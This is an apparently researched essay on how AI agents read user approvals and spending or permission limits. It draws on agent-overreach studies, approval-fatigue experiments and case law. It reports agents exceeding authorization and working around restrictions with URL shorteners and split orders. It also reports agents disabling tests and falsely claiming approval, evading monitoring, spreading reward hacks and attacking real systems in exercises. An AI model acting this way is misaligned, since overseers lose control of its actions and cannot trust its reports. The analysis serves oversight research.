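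According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier now gets more facts, such as whether there is any unsaved work before a command that could discard it. These facts help the classifier judge what a command would destroy, but they don't show whether the user meant "clean up" to include that.

### A test with look-alike targets

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests with deliberately unclear targets and scope. They wrote 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel jobs on a computer cluster, restart services or delete stored files. The wording ranged from "cancel the stale job job-dev-4812-a" to "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". Some requests covered one target and others a range, and some concerned systems in live use. For each request, they listed in advance which targets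 the agent could change and which it had to leave alone.

The agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 went beyond the user's authorization, and auto mode allowed 115 of those 142 (81.0%), partly because it doesn't review file edits inside the project, which made up 93 of the 253 actions. For example, when the agent couldn't find the command for deleting a stored file, it often edited the file that listed what was in storage.

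Of the actions it reviewed, the classifier let through 64 of the 91 unauthorized ones (70.3%) and blocked 22 of the 69 authorized ones. It reviewed every branch deletion and allowed 17 of the 22 that exceeded their authorization.

Ji and colleagues stress that this does not contradict Anthropic's 17% figure. Anthropic collected accidents from ordinary work, while Ji and colleagues' test put permitted and forbidden targets side by side under nearly identical names. Their test also covered one model and one version of auto mode, as of April 2026. Wu and colleagues compared auto mode with Caper but used an OpenAI model as the classifier, so their results reflect auto mode's design more than Anthropic's product.

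Some of the 22 blocked actions may also reflect a disagreement about authorization. Ji and colleagues count "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention" as permission to cancel that job. Under Anthropic's rules, an agent could reasonably treat it as a remark and wait for an instruction.

Their explanation of the misses is more worrying. The classifier tended to scrutinize commands that deleted many branches at once, but seldom those that deleted one particular branch belonging to someone else. They suggest that it treats breadth as a warning sign instead of checking whether each target belongs to the user. It can hardly check this, because it doesn't receive the tool output that would show who owns each target.

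### How agents treat unclear limits

The automated approver matters less if agents already stay within their limits. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often they do. The researchers, mostly from Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon, collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their users' instructions and used them to build 286 test tasks in ten areas, including travel, finance, healthcare and software.

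Each task came with the user's instruction, a definition of success and a list of actions that would exceed the instruction. In one, the user asks the agent to diagnose an error and consult an online forum. The agent may read the forum but not post there from the user's account. The software did not block the forbidden actions, and every task could be completed without them. A language model played the user and answered any questions the agent asked.

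Zhang and colleagues tested four models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They ran each model in three agent programs, with its reasoning effort set either low or high, for a total of 24 combinations and 6,864 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 read the record of each run and judged whether the agent had taken a forbidden action. A human reviewer checked 100 of the runs and agreed with Claude Opus 5.5's judgment on 97.

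Agents exceeded their instructions in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the combinations, and it was about the same in runs where the agent finished the task. More reasoning made almost no difference overall, with rates of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. In matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures led agents to exceed their instructions more often (23.5%) than planted malicious instructions did (17.6%).

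The 19.2% covers all 14 kinds of pressure in the tasks. Only two of these, vague scope and double meanings, involved unclear instructions, while others included outdated instructions and inconvenient rules. The figure counts only the forbidden actions listed for each task, so it misses any other overreach.

Even the judges could disagree about a limit. In one task, a performer asked the agent to send her show dates to a booking agent, and the agent also sent the venues, the cities, the ticket tier and a short memo. The human reviewer thought the extra details went beyond "dates", a view close to the literal reading. The model judge considered them useful context, which fits the purpose reading.

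Agents exceeded their instructions in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, agent program, reasoning effort and subject area. This doesn't prove that asking caused the lower rate, since runs in which the agent asks may differ in other ways. The simulated user was also unusually helpful. It always answered, knew what it wanted and refused every forbidden action the agent proposed.

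A second experiment, in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested the effect of unclear instructions more directly. The researchers worded each of 69 maintenance jobs in 32 ways, while keeping the files, the tools and the correct action the same. The wording varied in how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and whether a mistake would be contained or would spread to shared systems. They ran five combinations of agent and model, mostly with small models, and turned off all requests for confirmation.

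| | Exact target named | Vaguest description of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent acted | 70.9% | 59.5% |
| Of those, the agent did the right thing and nothing more | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| Of those, the agent changed something it should not have | 9.6% | 75.1% |

When the agents didn't know which object the user meant, they usually picked a plausible one and went ahead. They asked more often as the target became vaguer, since they could see several candidates and ask which was right. But the possible damage hardly affected how often they acted, which was in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have been contained and 64.0% when it would have spread.

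The surrounding software also affected how often agents asked. The same small OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs inside Codex but in only 10.5% inside OpenCode, an open-source alternative. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier because it gives the agent a specific tool for it. If so, whether an unclear approval leads to a wrong action depends partly on whether the designer included such a tool.

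### When a question is worth the interruption

A simple rule can show when an agent should ask. Let *p* be the chance that the agent has misunderstood, *L* the loss if it has, and *c* the cost of interrupting the user. The agent should ask when

*p* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose, for illustration, that a question takes the user one minute to answer, and the agent thinks there is a 5% chance it has the wrong branch. If the branch holds 600 minutes of work that nobody could recover, the expected loss is 0.05 × 600 = 30 minutes, so the question is well worth asking. If the user could redo the work in 10 minutes, the expected loss is half a minute, and the agent should go ahead without asking.

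The agent should ask whenever *p* is greater than *c*/*L*. For the 600-minute loss, this threshold is one in 600, so even a fairly confident agent should ask. For the 10-minute loss, it is one in ten. The agents in the second experiment departed from this rule, since greater possible damage barely made them more cautious.

The rule also depends on the agent's estimate of *p*, which may be far too low. When the targets were vaguest, agents that acted changed something they shouldn't have about three times in four. At that rate, even a mistake that wastes 10 minutes has an expected loss of 7.5 minutes, which justifies a question, but an agent that put its chance of error at 5% would not ask.

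Often the agent can reduce *L* instead of asking. If it saves a copy of each branch before deleting it, the user might lose 10 minutes to a mistake instead of 600, and the agent no longer needs to interrupt him. This is better than asking when the user is away. But a copy can't undo an email or a payment, and it is little help to a colleague who doesn't know it exists.

Applying the rule to one item at a time can give the wrong answer. Suppose each of the twelve branches on the server has a 1% chance of holding 60 minutes of work that somebody needs. The expected loss for each branch is 0.6 minutes, so no single deletion justifies a one-minute question. The expected loss for all twelve is 7.2 minutes, which justifies asking one question that lists them all.

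So far the rule assumes that a question always prevents the mistake. It won't if the user agrees without reading. Let *q* be the chance that the user's answer catches the error. The rule then becomes

*q* × *p* × *L* > *c*.

People's attention falls as prompts accumulate. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, paid testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If *q* falls in the same way, a question about the 600-minute loss is worth 0.17 × 30 = 5.1 minutes early in the session and 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 minutes later, which still narrowly passes the test. With a 200-minute loss, the value falls from 1.7 minutes to 0.5, so the question no longer passes later in the session.

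Each question therefore takes a minute of the user's time and also makes later questions less useful. Suppose an agent asks 50 trivial questions and then one about a 5% chance of losing 6,000 minutes of work, which is an expected loss of 300 minutes. The important question would save 51 of those minutes on average if the agent asked it first, but it saves only 15 if the agent asks it last. The trivial questions therefore add 36 minutes to the expected loss, on top of the 50 minutes the user spends answering them.

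These figures probably understate the value of a good question, because the testers were answering permission prompts, which a person can dismiss with a single key. A user can't answer "Should I delete the six branches on your computer, or also the twelve on the server?" with a reflexive "yes", so they have to read at least enough to choose.

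## When an agent keeps to the words and defeats their point

Even when a user has made her wishes clear and an agent has good reason to know what she meant, it can follow her words in a way that defeats their purpose. This is different from misunderstanding an ambiguous request, as when an agent told to delete "old branches" deletes the wrong ones.

AI researchers study a similar behavior called reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes it as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. A spending limit is one such check.

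### Three orders of $450

Suppose an office manager lets an agent buy supplies without asking her, as long as no order exceeds $500. She has told the agent in a note that she wants to see any larger purchase before the office pays for it. The agent tries to order nine chairs at $150 each, for a total of $1,350, but the purchasing software rejects the order because it is over the limit. The agent then places three orders for three chairs each, at $450 an order, and all three go through.

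The manager's note and the refused order make it hard to call this a misunderstanding. If the agent had bought three chairs on Monday, toner on Wednesday and paper on Friday for the same $1,350, nobody would accuse it of getting around the limit. The case is harder if the agent bought the chairs from three shops because none had more than three in stock, though the manager would probably still want to hear about it.

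Read literally, the approval covers all three orders, because each is under $500. To be careful, the manager could also cap the total. But with a cap of $500 a week, the agent could still spread the chairs over three weeks, and the software would block a legitimate $250 paper order in the same week as a $300 toner order. A tighter cap would make splitting slower but also block more purchases she would have been happy with.

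The result is less obvious under the purpose reading, because the purpose of the task is to get chairs, and three orders achieve that as well as one. An agent could even argue that it had to split the order, since the software had refused the single one. An explicit limit takes priority over the task's purpose, but the agent never exceeded the limit as written. The purpose reading rules out the split only if it applies to restrictions as well as permissions. The purpose of this limit is to let the manager see large purchases first.

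The effects reading does not clearly rule out the split purchase. The manager left the number of orders open, so she could foresee several in one week. The split purchase costs the office no more than the chairs, toner and paper would have. She could reply that she did not foresee a $1,350 purchase of chairs that nobody showed her. That complaint is fair, but it is more about how the agent bypassed her than about any effect of the orders.

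On the agency-law reading, the approval does not cover splitting the order, because the agent knew that the manager wanted to decide on purchases of this size herself. The approval would cover the split if the agent knew that she had set the limit only because the office's card declines single charges above $500. A loyal agent would then split the order, because the manager would want it to.

The shop saw three ordinary orders, so it can probably hold the office to them under apparent authority. The dispute is therefore mainly between the manager and the company that provides the agent.

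### Obedient but disloyal

An agent can follow its instructions to the letter and still fail in its duties, as DeMott argues in her 2014 essay on interpreting instructions. In her example, an agent told to buy no more horses buys none but helps a rival of the principal. The agent has obeyed the order but is still disloyal. Under section 8.04 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement*, an agent may not assist the principal's competitors during the agency relationship. This duty comes from the relationship itself, so the instruction does not have to mention rivals.

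DeMott makes a related point about vague words such as "crowd". Nobody can say exactly how many people make a crowd, so an agent has some freedom to decide. But the duty of loyalty bars the agent from stretching the word for its own gain. Suppose the organizer of a fair tells an agent to hire extra guards if a crowd forms, and a security firm secretly pays the agent for each guard. If the agent calls 15 people a crowd to collect the payment, it has breached its duty, even if someone could honestly use the word that way.

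The rule on self-dealing is even stricter. Under section 8.03, an agent may not deal with the principal as the other party to a transaction connected with the agency. If the agent secretly owned the shop that sold the chairs, buying them would be a breach even at the ordinary price of $150. This is because the manager relied on the agent to judge whether these were the right chairs and whether to bargain, and an agent on both sides of the sale has a reason to judge badly. She would also have trouble proving that the price was unfair, because the agent did the comparing.

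As with a hidden commission, the manager's approval of the price cures the breach only if the manager also knew who owned the shop. The same is true when an AI shopping agent's provider sells its own goods through the agent.

In all these examples, the agent favors itself or someone else at the principal's expense. The agent that split the chair order favored nobody, so the examples support only part of the argument against what it did.

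### A power used for the wrong purpose

English company law requires directors to use each of their powers only for the purposes for which the company gave it to them, whether or not anyone gains from a breach. The UK Supreme Court applied this proper-purpose rule in *Eclairs Group Ltd v JKX Oil & Gas plc* (2015).

JKX's constitution allowed its board to question shareholders about who had an interest in their shares and suspend the votes of those who gave inadequate answers. In 2013 the board believed that two large shareholders were trying to take control of the company. It questioned them, found their answers inadequate, and suspended their votes shortly before the annual meeting. The shareholders challenged the suspension in court.

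The Supreme Court set the suspension aside even though the board had followed the terms of the power. The power existed to make shareholders provide information, to protect the company from making decisions without it, and to penalize shareholders who failed to provide it. The board had used it to affect the result of the votes at the meeting. Lord Sumption, who gave the leading judgment, distinguished exceeding a power's terms from abusing the power, which means acting within its terms but for an improper reason.

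Directors can break the rule without being dishonest, while sincerely trying to help the company, just as the agent was trying to get the office its chairs. This makes the case a closer match for the split purchase than a secret commission would be.

The manager can therefore object to the three orders in two ways. She can say that they were one order for $1,350 and so exceeded the limit. Or she can accept that the wording of the limit permitted each order but say that this is not enough, because the agent used its power to make small purchases in order to make a large one. The second objection does not require redefining "order", and an accurate purchasing log would not settle it.

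The rule can be hard to apply to an approval. A court can work out the purpose of a company's power from a long document and its commercial setting, but a standing approval may be one line in a settings file. "Maximum $500 per order" might be meant to give the manager oversight, to limit fraud, or to fit the card's limit. Without her note, the agent would have had less reason to know which.

An agent may also have mixed reasons. Suppose the shop delivers small orders a day sooner, so splitting the order both speeds up delivery and avoids the limit. Lord Sumption favored asking whether the directors would have made the same decision without the improper purpose, but most of the other judges left open whether this was the right test. It is hard to apply to a board because nobody can rerun the meeting, but a tester can often rerun an agent on the same task and shop without the $500 limit, enough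 times to allow for variation between runs. If the agent then usually places a single order, the limit was probably its reason for splitting.

### The officer who was allowed to search

The best authority for the opposite view is *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had a valid login to a license plate database, which his department allowed him to search only for police work. An acquaintance who was secretly working with the FBI offered him about $5,000 to look up a woman's plate, and he ran the search. Prosecutors charged him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to "exceed authorized access" to a computer.

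The US Supreme Court ruled six to three that Van Buren had not exceeded his access. Under the Act, people exceed their access if they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases. Van Buren was entitled to get license-plate records from the database, so his bad reason for getting this one did not matter. The Court compared the test to asking whether a gate is up or down.

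The Court relied mainly on the Act's definition of the offence, but it also explained why a test based on purpose would be troubling. Many employers let staff use work computers only for business. If breaking that rule exceeded authorized access, an employee who read the news or sent a private email on a work computer would be committing a federal crime. Someone who broke a website's terms by embellishing a dating profile might be committing one too. Guilt would also depend on how a private organization worded its policy. The same personal search might be a crime if the employer banned "access for personal purposes", but not if it banned "personal use of the information".

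Someone could defend the split purchase by arguing that the manager set an approval threshold of $500 and each order fell below it. They could add that software can compare 450 with 500 but cannot inspect a motive, and that an agent needs to know before it acts whether it has permission.

Justice Thomas argued in his dissent that permission to use someone else's property often depends on the reason for using it. A valet may take a customer's car to park it but not to go for a joyride. An employee may be entitled to set off the alarm when there is a fire but not to delay a meeting. In both examples, as with the chairs, the person was allowed to perform the physical act itself.

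The majority's worries apply much less to approvals. A criminal law applies to millions of strangers who need clear warning of what could send them to prison, while the manager's limit applies to one agent that works for her, has her note, and can ask her a question in seconds. A mistake also does less harm, because if the agent wrongly concludes that she would object, the chairs just arrive a little later.

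Under the decision, Van Buren's search was within his authorized access for purposes of the criminal statute, but it still broke his department's policy. It probably also breached his duty as an agent to his employer, because under section 8.05 of the *Restatement* an agent may not use the principal's property or confidential information for the agent's own purposes or a third party's.

Part of the worry does carry over. Private wording can be arbitrary in civil disputes too, and the Act itself allows some victims to sue. A manager who regrets buying the chairs might claim that her limit had a purpose she never mentioned. Under the agency-law reading, that purpose counts only if the agent knew of it, or should have known, when it acted. The manager's case is strong because of her note. If she had told the agent only to "order what we need", she would have little reason to complain about three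 orders.

*Van Buren* left open whether the gates are only technical barriers or can also be limits in contracts and policies. Designers of approval software face the same question. If only the limits the software enforces count, a user who states her wishes in a message has less protection than one who finds the right setting.

### Police forms, paywalls and cheating rates

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases in which Claude had acted on real websites in ways the company did not intend. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal.

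In one case, an agent's behavior closely resembled compliance with the words alone. Claude Haiku 4.5's job was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts that Anthropic had forbidden it to buy anything, give out personal data, log in or open accounts. Anthropic had also ruled out destructive submissions, but not submitting forms in general. On a page about an unsolved homicide, the model filled in a police form with an invented tip. The police department's system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on for investigation.

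A false tip to the police is arguably destructive, in which case the model broke the rules outright. If it isn't, the model kept to the list but defeated its obvious point, which was to avoid harming anyone outside the test. Either way, the result doesn't show that the model noticed a gap in the list and used it, because it may never have considered that a real detective could read the form.

In other cases, Claude worked around restrictions. It used URL shorteners to get past limits in its page-fetching tool, which is a fairly close parallel to splitting an order. It also reached data that a website had protected with a fee or an access token. The comparison with *Van Buren* helps distinguish these cases from the police form. The form was open to anyone, so the objection is to what the model did with it. Even someone who thinks purpose is irrelevant can object to the model reaching the protected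 data, because access to it was restricted.

These cases show that a list of forbidden actions can leave out something serious, and that an agent may treat a restriction as an obstacle. They provide little evidence of how often either happens. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic gave neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs. The police form came up in an automated test, so it is not evidence about how agents treat a person's "yes".

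In December 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. At the high end, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

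The exact scores are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, but plausible values range from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its rank among the low scorers could easily change. This uncertainty is far too small to explain the gap between the highest and lowest scores.

According to Faisal, the behaviors Gray Swan counts as cheating include tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a large file that another team was still using. This freed up space but harmed the people the store was for. The rates therefore cover more than technical compliance, and they don't measure what agents do after a person approves or refuses something.

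A model's cheating rate matters to anyone choosing how to enforce an approval. The manager's $500 limit means the same thing whichever model her agent runs on, and she probably doesn't know that model's cheating rate. But relying on the agent to respect the limit's purpose is much riskier with some models than with others. If the model often cheats, the software should look for linked orders itself.

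Some evidence from real work shows that agents know what their users want when they act against it, which neither source establishes. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 coding sessions and found severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2% of them and of misrepresenting success in about 2%. Some agents reasoned that they should not disable a project's tests and then quietly disabled them. Others falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work, which is a reason not to rely on an agent's own record of its approvals.

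Letting a technicality pass may also encourage more of them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents. Nearly every agent copied a teammate's cheat when it was labeled "accepted", and most copied it even when it was labeled "rejected". Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. If the manager lets the three chair orders stand, other purchasing agents that can read the order history may start splitting orders too. Telling the first agent that it was wrong might not prevent this if the others can still see what it did.

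### An agent with nothing to gain

The duty of loyalty developed largely to deal with people tempted to put their own interests first. Sections 8.02 to 8.05 of the *Restatement* forbid taking benefits from third parties, dealing with the principal as an adverse party, competing with the principal, and misusing the principal's property or information. In each case, the agent or somebody else stands to gain. The AI agent that split the order took no commission and owned no shop, and it may have split the order only to finish the job.

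That motive can still cause serious harm. Anthropic investigated earlier incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. It found that the models kept trying to solve the exercises, except in some cases where they tried to end the task, and that they did not try to hide what they had done. In a variation that made it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still attacked. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The models behaved more like an employee so determined to meet a goal that he ignores everyone he might hurt than like a broker who takes bribes.

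Under section 7.07, an employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits within the scope of employment. An act falls outside that scope if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee did not intend to serve any of the employer's purposes. A driver who speeds to deliver a parcel on time is still doing the employer's work, even if the employer has forbidden speeding, so a person he hits can sue the employer. Software is not an employee, but the comparison suggests that a company should not escape responsibility to outsiders merely because its agent went too far in trying to finish a task the company had set.

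An agent owes the principal a duty to stay within actual authority, whatever the agent's motive. Section 8.01 also requires the agent to act loyally "for the principal's benefit", which is a broader duty than avoiding conflicts of interest. The office manager wants chairs, but she also wants to control her budget, so an agent that considers only the chairs puts the task ahead of her interests.

So loyalty can still be the standard for interpreting the manager's approval, even though selfishness isn't why the agent departed from it.

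Some cheating does look more like self-interest. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for results that pass a check, so a model can learn to pass the check without doing the work. An agent that deletes a failing test and reports success hasn't finished the task. Its training has given it something like its own interest in appearing to succeed, which conflicts with the user's interest much as a commission would. The comparison is loose because a high score isn't money, but the older rules on conflicts of interest fit better here.

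The usual remedies for disloyalty are less useful against an agent that is only trying to finish its task. A court can make a broker hand over a secret profit, but the agent that bought the chairs made none. Disclosing its interests would not help either, because it has no stake in the shop. The manager needs to know that one of her limits is blocking the purchase, and the agent could have told her when the software refused the first order: "The nine chairs cost $1,350, which is above your $500 limit. Should I order them?"

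## Whether a hurried or misinformed approval still binds

The office manager might press "yes" to the question about the nine chairs without reading it, even though it contained the information she needed. Or she might read every word and still be misled, because the agent left out that the shop doesn't take chairs back.

On the literal reading, her approval covers the order either way, since the call that ran is the one she approved. The purpose reading gives the same result as long as the office needs chairs. On the effects reading, missing information narrows what she approved, because she could not foresee being stuck with the chairs, but carelessness does not. The agency-law reading depends on what the agent could tell. An agent that knew about the returns policy and kept quiet can't reasonably believe that she accepted it. If a "yes" arrives half a second after a long prompt appears,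 the agent has some reason to doubt that anyone read the prompt.

How much any of this matters in practice depends on how often people approve things they have not taken in.

### What a 93% approval rate measures

The most quoted figure comes from Anthropic, which reported in early 2026 that users accept 93% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. The figure is only an acceptance rate, though researchers often cite it as a sign of approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying attention after too many prompts. Anthropic did not report the number of users, the period covered, a breakdown by type of command, or how many of the requests should have been refused.

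In August 2026 Anthropic put the approval rate at 97%. It accepted that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argued that such a high rate suggests many users approve by reflex. That may be true, but the rate alone is not enough to establish it.

Let *b* be the share of requests that a user ought to refuse, *f* the share of good requests she refuses, and *m* the share of bad ones she approves. Her overall approval rate is

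(1 − *b*)(1 − *f*) + *b* × *m*.

If 3% of requests are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of all requests. So does someone who refuses 3% at random without reading any. Telling these two reviewers apart requires knowing *m*, which Anthropic's figure doesn't include.

Anthropic's better evidence is that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, but 3% of single commands. So people using the same product refuse often when it asks about something they care to read. The gap may have another explanation, though, because rejecting a plan is often a way of asking for a different one, while few people have views on how an agent should run a routine command like listing a folder.

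The 97% approval rate also leaves out every command that no longer triggers a prompt. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned the prompts off altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

### What people notice when a request is bad

Surveys of the products can't fill this gap. Wang and colleagues used public documentation and had no participants. They do explain why users' attention would suffer. One request to reorganize a program's login code can set off dozens of prompts, one for each file and command. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control. This too is evidence about designs more than about the people who use them.

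To measure *m*, someone has to plant bad requests and count how many people approve them. In the experiment that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved, and allowed six that testers had refused.

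The human approvers did poorly, but these numbers probably exaggerate the problem. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a disk had been wiped. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and many may have thought their job was to finish the coding task. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was about to make auto mode the default. Still, these limitations are unlikely to fully explain a rate of 13.6% for commands chosen to be obviously dangerous.

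*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* includes an experiment on how much a better prompt helps. Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which were harmless and half of which violated what the user had said. In one violation, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent asks to send the auditor a file called `report.csv`, which it has filled with raw invoice rows. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine.

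The researchers gave each volunteer one of four displays. The first showed a short description of the action. The second added the exact parameters, and the third added the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth showed the same facts as the third but connected them in a sentence just above the buttons, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows."

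| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension questions answered correctly | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| With exact parameters | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| With instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| With the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

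People shown only a description approved more than half of the unsafe requests, even though they were volunteers in a 20-minute session with nothing else to do. This suggests that a good part of the failure comes from what the prompt leaves out, not just from fatigue. Most of the improvement came from adding information. The benefit of the last step, from the log to the stated consequence, is uncertain. After adjustment it was about 8 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a 20-point improvement to a 4-point worsening. Stating the consequence didn't help when the breach depended on a chain of several earlier steps, and volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either display. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance, and they treat it as exploratory.

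The figures in the first row also show that an overall approval rate reveals little about how people review requests. Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, far more than in ordinary work. If one in a hundred were unsafe and people made errors at the same rates, they would approve 0.99 × 91.7% + 0.01 × 55.0%, or about 91% of all requests. People who read the prompts but miss most of the unsafe requests could therefore produce a rate close to Anthropic's first figure.

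People also approve actions more selectively than they would if they were clicking mindlessly. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 94% of the required ones and 40% of the others. Approval of the others varied widely: 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, about a third let it read bank transactions or buy a $25 lounge pass, and 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

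Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. If the prompt plainly describes a call to the airport and the user says yes, she has arguably just widened the task, which she is entitled to do. For this reason, Yan measures whether an action was part of the task separately from whether the participant liked it.

A second group of 35 people set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the actions outside the task. Of the 148 such actions that ran in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and 15 ran automatically. The comparison with the first group is imperfect because people who had chosen "never" did not see the prompts, and Yan recruited some of the second group later,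 without random assignment. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that asking people less often is enough to make them decide more carefully.

Professionals describe something similar. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). About three quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and a third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so respondents probably read requests less carefully than these figures suggest. One interviewee had approved an action and then watched the agent do something different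 from what they expected.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approvals as a sign of a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect tiredness. This matters for the agency-law reading because an agent that has received forty approvals for similar commands may take them as evidence of what its principal wants, when they mostly show that she is busy.

Incident reports give evidence of both causes, too many prompts and too little information in them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and traced 105 of them partly to how users reviewed actions. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt had shown a command, such as `python3 setup.py`, but not its effect on the files. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so these counts don't show how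 common such failures are.

What a user does on the screen may be a poor guide to whether they are paying attention. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements, heart activity, clicks and typing of 36 people completing programming tasks with an agent. Sometimes the agent's code contained a defect that passed every visible check. Participants often missed these defects while feeling highly confident. They ran generic checks that could not have exposed the fault, or saw evidence of it and misread it. When the code visibly failed, they readily found the problem. Reviewing finished code differs from answering an approval prompt, but if busy, confident people can miss a defect, a log of scrolling and clicking can't establish that an approver understood what they approved.

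### An instruction that binds despite deception

Since nobody can know for certain what an approver was thinking, the law often relies on what she did, as in the UK Supreme Court's *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023). In 2018 a fraudster who claimed to work for Britain's financial regulator, alongside the National Crime Agency, persuaded Fiona Philipp to move £700,000 from her Barclays account to two accounts in the United Arab Emirates. According to Wedlake Bell's *Quincecare Duty Redefined* (2023), a police officer had visited her and her husband at home and warned them of the fraud, but she went to a branch and authorized the payments anyway. The money was lost, and she sued the bank, arguing that it should have held back the payments while it had reasonable grounds to suspect a fraud.

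The court rejected that argument. A bank has a strict duty to carry out its customer's payment instructions, and it is not responsible for judging whether the payment is wise. If the instruction is clear and comes from the customer herself, "no inquiries are needed to clarify or verify what the bank must do" (quoted by the barristers' chambers Fountain Court, 2026). The court did let one part of her claim go to trial, on whether Barclays should have done more to get the money back (Guildhall Chambers, 2023).

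Mrs Philipp was wrong about why she was paying, but she knew that she was sending £700,000 and where it was going. If a screen shows a payment of £120 and the software sends £1,200, the customer has not clearly instructed the bank to pay £1,200, and the bank cannot rely on *Philipp*. The decision therefore closely fits the literal reading, because it holds people to the content of what they approved, whatever their reasons. It also explains why payment systems protect the display so carefully, as the Agent Payments Protocol does with its trusted surface.

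The result changes when someone else gives the instruction on the customer's behalf. Maitland Chambers explains that a dishonest agent acts outside its actual authority, so the bank must rely on the agent's apparent authority, which it cannot do if it has reason to doubt the agent. Fountain Court adds that if such a bank pays without making reasonable inquiries, it has acted without the customer's authority and may not take the money from the customer's account.

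When an AI agent sends a payment, the bank could treat the agent like a banking app, as a tool through which the customer gives her own instructions. The bank would then have no duty to question the payment. Or it could treat the agent as something like a representative, in which case it ought to question a first-ever transfer of the whole balance to a foreign account at 3 a.m. The second approach better protects the customer if a stranger has taken over the agent by email, but it would be harder to justify if she confirmed the payment herself.

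### Handing over the card

American law reaches a similar result for people who let someone else use their account. Regulation E protects consumers against "unauthorized" electronic transfers from their bank accounts, including debit card payments. BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, which reproduces the regulation, defines an unauthorized transfer as one that another person starts without actual authority and that brings the consumer no benefit. But the definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave the "access device" to, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorized.

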